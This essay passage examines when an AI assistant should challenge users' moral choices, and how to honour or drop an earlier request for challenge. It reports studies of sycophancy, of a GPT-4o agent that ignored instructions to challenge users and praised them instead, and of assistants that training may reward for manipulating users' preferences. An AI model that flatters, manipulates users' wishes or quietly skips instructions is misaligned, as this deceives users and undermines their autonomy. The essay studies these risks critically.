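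Both companies let a guess about what users would endorse, such as being challenged, influence the model's reply, but they give more weight to honesty, harm and the user's own choice. That seems wise while nobody knows how common the wish for challenge is, though a user who has it and never mentions it will probably be challenged less than she would like.

### How often assistants question users' values

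Published rules are an imperfect guide to what models do. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025, all of which called for interpretation and not just facts. A language model classified how Claude responded to each user's values. Claude strongly resisted those values in 3.0% of the conversations, meaning that it refused a request or actively promoted opposing values, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. When people asked about relationships or their own well-being, Claude more typically reframed their values, acknowledging the concern and then suggesting another way to see it.

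Reframing is closer to a moral challenge than refusal is. But the category would also include advising a perfectionist to be easier on himself, so we can't tell from it how often Claude questioned whether users were doing right. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than current models.

A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The other 91% weren't necessarily challenging, since a reply can avoid flattery without questioning anything. The high figure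 for relationships is discouraging because relationship advice often affects someone else's interests.

Even explicit instructions from a developer may not produce challenges. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined all 17,930 turns from two studies of a GPT-4o agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The agent followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. It was also instructed not to flatter participants and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Participants would have had no way to notice the missing challenges, because nothing in the conversation showed that a question had been left out.

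The same agent did press people to make decisions. It asked again if they hesitated, while the written survey used for comparison presented each decision once. The people it pressed most ended up most doubtful about their plans. The pressing may not have caused the doubt, since people with more doubts would also hesitate more. Still, the result is a reason for an assistant that is only guessing at a wish to ask once and then leave the matter alone.

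### When the assistant produces the wish

An assistant could also create the wish it claims to serve. Suppose for several weeks it tells Nadia that she seems to explain herself a lot, asks whether this bothers her, and praises her whenever she admits to an excuse. She then asks it to keep her honest. Her instruction is worded exactly like the one she gave in the original case, but it is poor evidence that the assistant's earlier remarks were justified.

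Her approval can be circular evidence in the same way. The assistant might start challenging her with no sign that she wants it, gradually persuade her that she needs it, and then treat her thanks as proof that she had wanted it. The assistant has reason to be careful with such thanks. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which covers the same research as *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgment.

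*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) explains how ordinary training methods can encourage an AI to change its users' preferences. Those methods usually assume that preferences stay fixed. If an AI can change them, the value of its behaviour depends on whether it is judged by the person's preferences before or after the change.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Nadia has ten conversations with an assistant. At the start, she scores a conversation as 1 if the assistant doesn't challenge her and −1 if it does. The assistant can avoid challenging her in all ten, or it can spend the first persuading her that she has a problem with excuses, which she experiences as a challenge, and then challenge her in the other nine. Once persuaded, she scores each conversation with a challenge as 3.

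| Preferences used for scoring | Leave her alone | Persuade her, then challenge her |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time of each conversation | 10 | −1 + (9 × 3) = 26 |
| Hers at the end | 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Hers at the start | 10 | 10 × (−1) = −10 |

If the assistant aims to satisfy the preferences Nadia has at the time or at the end, it should persuade her to want challenges. Its score rises when she becomes easier to please, so persuading her would raise it even if she had never made an unfair excuse. Scoring by her preferences at the start removes that incentive. But then, if a conversation with Grace led Nadia to want challenges, the assistant would keep serving a preference she had given up.

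A stricter rule would let the AI influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to being left alone. This would block the assistant's campaign, because Nadia initially scores it at −10, but it would also block many lessons that people resist at first and are later glad of. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious.

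A principled test for good influence would remove much of the difficulty. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, looks for one and doubts that it exists. The essay is about hypothetical future systems with motivations modelled on the human brain, and Byrnes declines to comment on language models, but the distinction between counsel and manipulation matters for both. In Byrnes's account, people tend to call an interaction "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. They also think of a manipulated action as one that traces back to somebody else's free will, but all desires have earlier causes, including the ones people regard as most their own.

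Byrnes considers testing for manipulation by comparing what a person wants after talking to an AI with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Almost any useful remark would count as manipulation by that standard. If the assistant points out that a member of the running group works in Nadia's office and will know the note is false, she may well change her mind, and nobody would call that brainwashing. Byrnes also considers asking whether the AI moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth exploring but doesn't know how to train a system to aim at it. An assistant that tried would also need to know what someone like Nadia-Plus thinks.

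An AI could instead provide relevant information without trying to influence what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain a new and difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and that what people believe affects what they want. This objection seems weaker for simple moral questions. An assistant can try to make sure Nadia has noticed that the note is untrue without trying to influence whether she sends it. It would lose that neutrality if its training rewarded it whenever she asked for more challenges.

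### Four safeguards and what they miss

Even if no definition cleanly separates counsel from manipulation, practical checks might catch the worst cases. An assistant could require that the user had the wish before the assistant influenced them. This check would catch the campaign of remarks, since Nadia had no wish to be challenged when the campaign began. It would miss a wish that an earlier version of the assistant had planted or that came from the company's advertising. It would also reject a good wish that Nadia formed after an honest conversation with the assistant. Christman's condition, that she would not disown the wish if she knew its history, could allow that one. But successful persuasion might also make her approve of how she was persuaded.

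Disclosure would catch methods that work only in secret. Askell and colleagues suggest a similar test: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. "I've been praising you for admitting to excuses so that you would ask for more of this" would presumably put Nadia off. But pressure can also work in the open. People know that advertisements are trying to sell them things and still buy them, and the career agent repeated its questions openly. An assistant also can't disclose a method that nobody has noticed, such as a habit, picked up in preference training, of replying warmly to confessions.

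Nadia's approval would be more convincing if she still wanted the challenges after a month without the assistant, because a passing mood or a taste for its praise would then be a less likely explanation. This check fails if the assistant has convinced her of something false, such as that she is a chronic liar, because she will still believe it after the month away. Anthropic found some evidence of such a pattern. Users' ratings fell below the usual level when they seemed to have acted on an AI's distorted judgments about values or about what to do, but stayed favourable when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Lasting approval also can't justify the first challenge, because it comes afterwards.

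An easy way to decline protects some people from the start. The assistant could say, "Tell me if you'd rather I didn't mention this kind of thing", and Marcus would tell it. Ruth probably wouldn't, because turning down a moral question would feel to her like proof of selfishness. People may also put up with questions out of politeness, or never notice the influence if it consists of small changes of emphasis in the drafts they receive. If the assistant produced a user's wish to be challenged, that user won't want to decline.

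These checks would be excessive for a single question about the running group, since little depends on it and Nadia can ignore it. They matter more when an assistant is about to start challenging someone regularly, and then it makes sense to use them together because they miss different cases. They could still all fail at once. For example, last year's version of an assistant might have persuaded a user that she needed constant correction. This year's version could then find the wish already in place, describe its methods honestly, see that she still approves after a month's break, and offer her an easy way out, which she doesn't want. Her present conversations wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone outside the company would need to look at the older ones and check whether the developer had rewarded its models for requests like hers.

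## What should happen when a user asked to be challenged and now wants it to stop?

In the original case, Nadia gave her instruction freely months ago. The assistant ignores that instruction if it says nothing about Owen, but if it speaks up, it may be ignoring what she is asking for now.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to untie him even if he begs. Few people think the crew should have obeyed the later order. Ulysses had predicted exactly what he would ask for and why, and he would have died if they had given in.

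### Schelling on self-command

The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes conflicts like this from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who expects to want to watch the late film usually books a hotel room with a television. But he may book a room without one to stop himself from watching it. Nadia did something similar when she asked the assistant to point out excuses she would rather not hear about.

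Schelling asks what a helper should do when someone asks for a promise and later releases the helper from it. In familiar cases, people side with the earlier self. They keep the car keys from a drunk friend who asked them to when sober, and they drag a sleeper out of bed as requested. The later self seems to lack something, such as full alertness, or to be overcome by passion or panic. But Schelling admits that he is biased, because he writes only when he is awake, when the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. Anyone who calmly considers Nadia's case is in a similar position, because they don't have her director waiting for them.

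One of Schelling's examples comes from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab pleads with them to stop. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because Ahab would thank the sailors afterwards. He came to doubt that the thanks would prove anything, since they would come from a man who was no longer in pain. Nadia's gratitude next week would be weak evidence for the same reason.

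Schelling concludes that both selves can be authentic. The helper then doesn't have to work out which one is real, but does have to treat two parties with opposite needs fairly. The sailors had to either burn the wound or leave it, but an assistant can compromise. It can give Nadia her draft immediately, because she is in a hurry, along with one sentence about Owen to honor her earlier instruction.

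The law rarely enforces promises people make to themselves. According to Schelling, a guest at a weight-loss resort can't legally bind the management to keep him there when he asks to leave. Schelling sees this as a gap in the law, but he also sees good reasons for caution. A smoker who has sworn off cigarettes may learn that he is dying and might as well smoke. The wrong self may also make its commitment first, as Leo's arguably did when he asked for objections to his generosity. The law's main protection against impulsive decisions is compulsory delay, which works only if the impulse fades before the delay ends.

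### Parfit's Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, his ideals have faded and he asks her to revoke the document.

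Parfit contrasts the older nobleman with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can refuse the smoker's later pleas because addiction impairs his judgment. The nobleman is of sound mind, and most people believe that such a person can always release others from promises made to him. His wife can consistently refuse only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, the young man who no longer exists. Parfit finds this more plausible if a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memories, intentions and lasting traits, because these can weaken.

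Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the younger and older husband are separate parties, the younger one had no right to sign away the older one's land. The wife will probably have changed over twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. The husband also still has many of his old memories and traits, which should give him some right to release her.

Nadia's instruction is only months old. She remembers it and has the same job and much the same character, so she is still the person who gave it and can withdraw it. The assistant may have changed more than she has, since its developer could have replaced the underlying model. That matters less than the change in the nobleman's wife, because a new model can still read the stored instruction.

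### Psychiatric advance directives

Some people with mental illness make arrangements like Ulysses's with their doctors. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person records which treatments they want or refuse in a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, the person also consents in advance to compulsory treatment that they expect to refuse during the crisis. The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, but few people complete one, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

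The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) presumes that adults have the capacity to decide about their treatment. Only a court or two qualified professionals can declare otherwise, and at least one of the professionals must examine the person first. People who have capacity can revoke their directive in writing. When they sign it, they must state whether they also want to be able to revoke it while they lack capacity. Nobody can use a directive to keep a patient in hospital for more than 14 days in any 21, and people who would profit from the treatment cannot witness the signature.

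Under one rule, if people with capacity refuse a treatment they agreed to in their directive, they waive that provision but don't revoke it, unless they say they are revoking it. Nadia's "Just write it" could work the same way. It would set aside the question about Owen today and leave her instruction in force for next week.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK. Of 932 respondents, 77% thought it was a good idea for a person to be able to make an advance plan binding even if they disagreed with it during an episode. The researchers analysed the written reasons of 565 people, 82% of whom were in favour. Of the supporters, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 opponents, 40% said their thinking when unwell could be valid. Only about 6% of the people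 on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, so the results may not represent people with bipolar disorder in general.

The supporters mostly wanted doctors to overrule them when they couldn't think properly, which is different from being annoyed or in a hurry. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes such contracts for patients who, like Nadia, would probably still be competent when the contracts were enforced.

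| Case | What could happen if the helper gives in | Is the person's judgment impaired? | How the person can get free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | He dies | Yes, by the song | He can't until the ship has passed the Sirens |
| The nobleman | The peasants lose the land | No | His wife must agree |
| Someone with a self-binding directive | Their illness goes untreated and harms them | Yes, if professionals find that it is | They regain capacity or reach the time limit |
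| Nadia | Owen takes the blame and she breaks a resolution | Probably not | She ignores the question, deletes the instruction or uses another program |

An assistant can borrow some of these practices. It can treat the earlier request as evidence of what Nadia wants, distinguish refusing a challenge today from cancelling the request, and ask her in advance which words should count as cancelling. It has no similar justification for using force or for deciding that she is in no state to choose. It can't examine her, and its developer may profit from the decision. The low stakes make it easier to justify asking her a single question but harder to justify insisting on an answer.

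### Lang's Anchoring Problem

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses a personalised AI adviser that helps people live by their own standards. The adviser models the user both as they are now and as they want to become, then gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose a host offers meat to a user who has been trying to be a vegetarian. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that this isn't who she wants to be.

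The adviser could hold to the values the user began with ("drop anchor") or follow each revision she makes ("chase the horizon"). An adviser that always drops anchor will, for example, press vegetarianism on people who have sincerely given it up, while one that always chases the horizon will accept every excuse for a lapse. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these approaches the Anchoring Problem.

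Assuming that the two haven't simply misunderstood each other, Lang gives three possible explanations for such a denial:

- The adviser's model is wrong. Perhaps she only ever wanted to think more carefully about what she eats.
- Her values have really changed.
- She still holds the old value but denies it, either because she doesn't know herself well or because of akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment.

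Nadia may have meant her rule to cover only the excuses she makes to her own team, she may have decided that the rule was too harsh, or she may still want to own up to her mistakes but not this afternoon.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser contributes its record of what the user has said and done, and the user contributes self-knowledge and news of what has happened since. Each can ask the other for reasons. If the user held a value last month, the adviser assumes she still holds it unless something has changed. The adviser asks for more explanation of an abrupt, large and poorly motivated change than of one that is small and easy to understand. She has to explain why it should believe her values have changed, but she doesn't have to defend the new ones.

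The adviser can't veto the user's decision. It can only wait to revise its models of her until the conversation provides enough evidence. Meanwhile, it supports by default the outlook she has endorsed after deliberation. Lang draws on Callard's work on aspiration to explain why this support should be open to challenge. An outlook that tempts a person away from her considered judgment is sometimes the beginning of a better outlook, as it was for Huck Finn.

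Lang considers the objection that an adviser that serves people's own values might strengthen a eugenicist's resolve. Lang replies that developers could exclude values far outside mainstream debate, and that bad values are less likely to survive close examination. The second reply seems optimistic, since Leo might get better at defending selfishness. Lang also considers the worry that people trust machines too readily, so a user who is told what she "really" values may come to value it. Lang answers that some influence is unavoidable and that the adviser should use a restrained style unless the user chooses otherwise.

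The adviser might also just reinforce users' existing opinions. Lang thinks this depends on what they want, because the adviser will tell someone who hopes to be a better parent to spend time with their family. Finally, a user's values may be wrong. Lang accepts this and limits the adviser to predicting what users would tell themselves if they were more like the people they want to be.

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that a user and her AI adviser don't have equal power. The adviser can always tell her that she "felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and she may find its perfect recall hard to resist. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist. Thirty friends who remembered the same pattern would also be persuasive,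 as would the user's own journal.

However, thirty friends have each seen her in different circumstances, while the 132 occasions may all come from conversations that one assistant helped shape. The record also shows only what she used to value, so anyone who sincerely changes her mind contradicts her record the first time she says so.

### Can conversation tell the three explanations apart?

Conversation works best when the assistant has misunderstood the user. It can ask Nadia, "Did you mean messages like this one?", and she can correct it in a sentence. Lang suggests that "I never wanted that" is a sign that the assistant misunderstood her, and "I no longer want that" is a sign that her values have changed. But this assumes that she is truthful and knows herself well, since she could say either as an excuse.

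The user's feelings might help distinguish akrasia from a real change. Lang proposes that a sense of having betrayed one's integrity is some evidence of akrasia, while feeling estranged from the old aim suggests a real change. These signs are fallible, as Lang acknowledges. Ruth feels guilty whatever she does, and guilt can outlast the belief behind it, as in Watson's example of divorce.

Asking for reasons favours people who are good at giving them. Nadia could argue fluently that directors don't need to know who approved every price list, but her argument might be a rationalisation. Another user might have completely changed her mind but can only say that it doesn't feel right any more. Lang leaves open how to design advisers for people with little insight into themselves or a limited capacity for long discussions.

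The higher burden of proof for abrupt changes could also do harm. Suppose Ruth suddenly tells her assistant to stop checking her messages for selfish motives. The change is large and she may explain it badly, but it could be the start of her recovery. If the assistant asked her to justify it, she would have one more thing to feel guilty about. The burden should depend on whether wrongly accepting the change would be worse than wrongly resisting it, as well as on how sudden the change is.

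Lang makes a philosophical argument but doesn't test it with users, so nobody knows how often such conversations would reach the right answer. The assistant may learn more by waiting than by asking further questions. If Nadia objects to her rule only when she has an excuse to defend, weakness of will is the likelier explanation. If she still objects when she has no excuse to defend, she has probably changed her mind.

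### Product settings as commitment devices

Users already have tools that could keep a request to be challenged in effect from one day to the next. Custom instructions let a user save a request like Nadia's. Personality presets let users choose a manner, such as a blunter one. Study modes give students guiding questions instead of answers, and a student who wants the answer can switch the mode off.

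Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement that makes a plan harder to abandon. Schelling, in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, lists some strong ones, including letting someone else hold your car keys and keeping no alcohol in the house. Settings that make an assistant challenge its users are much weaker, because users can change them themselves. Most people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred to keep talking to the sycophantic assistant, so many users would probably switch a challenging one off.

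A little inconvenience can still separate a passing mood from a change of mind. Suppose each unwanted question costs Nadia an amount r in irritation, changing the setting costs her f in effort, and she expects n more questions. If she only wants to avoid today's question, she will change the setting when r is greater than f. If she wants to avoid all of them, she will change it when nr is greater than f. The setting therefore survives a bad mood but not a real change of mind when

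r < f < nr.

With r at 1, f at 3 and n at 20, she would leave the setting alone on a busy afternoon but change it if she had stopped believing in it. This fails if she can silence the assistant just by typing three words or opening a rival product. She may also keep an instruction she no longer wants because she never gets round to looking for the setting.

Users can seek some kinds of challenge without a stored setting. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) advises researchers to ask their question before revealing which answer they favour, and to have the AI act as a sceptic in a separate conversation. Nadia could start a new conversation and ask who is responsible when a manager approves a wrong price list, without saying that she is the manager, but she would have to want the answer at the time.

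Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, go further and propose assistants that are deliberately disagreeable, critical or even rude. They tried prompts on themselves and held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people designed imaginary systems. One author kept using a program that harshly criticised every idea because they found it so useful. An author also got a reply from another model that called quitting smoking a stupid idea. The researchers don't test whether antagonism benefits users, and most of what they describe is much harsher than the question about Owen.

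Its three conditions are still useful for moral challenge. Consent means that users opt in after a thorough briefing, can stop at any point, and face only the kind of antagonism they agreed to. Someone who wants criticism of their ideas hasn't agreed to attacks on their identity. Context means considering the user's mood and circumstances, since what helps one day may not help the next. Framing means explaining the antagonism's purpose or placing it within a story or role-play. Cai and colleagues also recommend debriefing users afterwards.

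The emergency stop leaves the user in control, whereas Ulysses survived because he had given up control. Cai and colleagues suggest that antagonism may help people precisely because they control it. But if any impatient phrase worked as a stop, Nadia would escape the questions on just the occasions when she had wanted to be asked them. She could avoid this by choosing a stop phrase in advance, such as "drop it". The assistant would then know that "just write it" meant only that she wanted no preamble.

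### "Just write it" under three policies

Nadia never chose such a phrase, so the assistant needs a policy for responding to what she typed. It could obey at once and send the message without comment. It could give her the draft with one reminder, then drop the subject if she doesn't take it up. Or it could require a cooling-off period.

| Policy | If she is giving in to temptation | If she has changed her mind | If she never meant messages like this |
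|---|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | She gets no help on the kind of occasion she had in mind | She gets what she wants | She gets what she wants |
| Remind once, then comply | She has a chance to reconsider | She reads one unwanted sentence | She reads one unwanted sentence and can correct the misunderstanding |
| Cooling-off period | She may reconsider, or write the message herself | She waits for nothing | She waits for nothing |

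If the assistant stops challenging Nadia as soon as she asks, it never nags her and doesn't have to work out why she wants it to stop. But her original request to be challenged then lapses whenever she is impatient, which is often when she needs it. Owen is also worse off, because nobody mentions him before the message goes out.

The assistant could remind her once by saying, "The draft is below. You asked me to point out excuses, and this leaves the director thinking the mistake was Owen's." The reminder is briefly irritating, and more so with repetition. If she gets ten a week, she may stop reading them, so the assistant should save them for cases that clearly fit her instruction. If she answers "I know, leave it", it should say no more about this message and keep the instruction for next time.

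The drawbacks of a cooling-off period depend on what the assistant delays. If it withholds the draft for an hour, it has in effect refused to help. Nadia could type three sentences herself or use another assistant, and the first assistant would have given her neither the draft nor a question about Owen.

Delaying only the cancellation of Nadia's instruction is much gentler. If she says, "Stop doing this from now on", the assistant could give her the draft, stop the questions immediately, and ask her the next day whether to delete the instruction for good. That would keep her from deleting it because of one bad afternoon, though even a one-day delay could be too much for Ruth. The assistant should do this only if Nadia chose it beforehand, as people in Washington choose whether they can revoke a directive. Otherwise, it should delete the instruction when she tells it to and confirm that it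 has done so.

Reminding Nadia once is the best default of the three, because it gives her earlier instruction some effect and does her little harm if the assistant has misjudged her. The assistant also doesn't need to know which of Lang's explanations is true. If she then cancels the instruction, the assistant no longer has a reason to question the note to her running group. It can still mention that Owen will take the blame, but only for his sake, as with Marcus's colleague.
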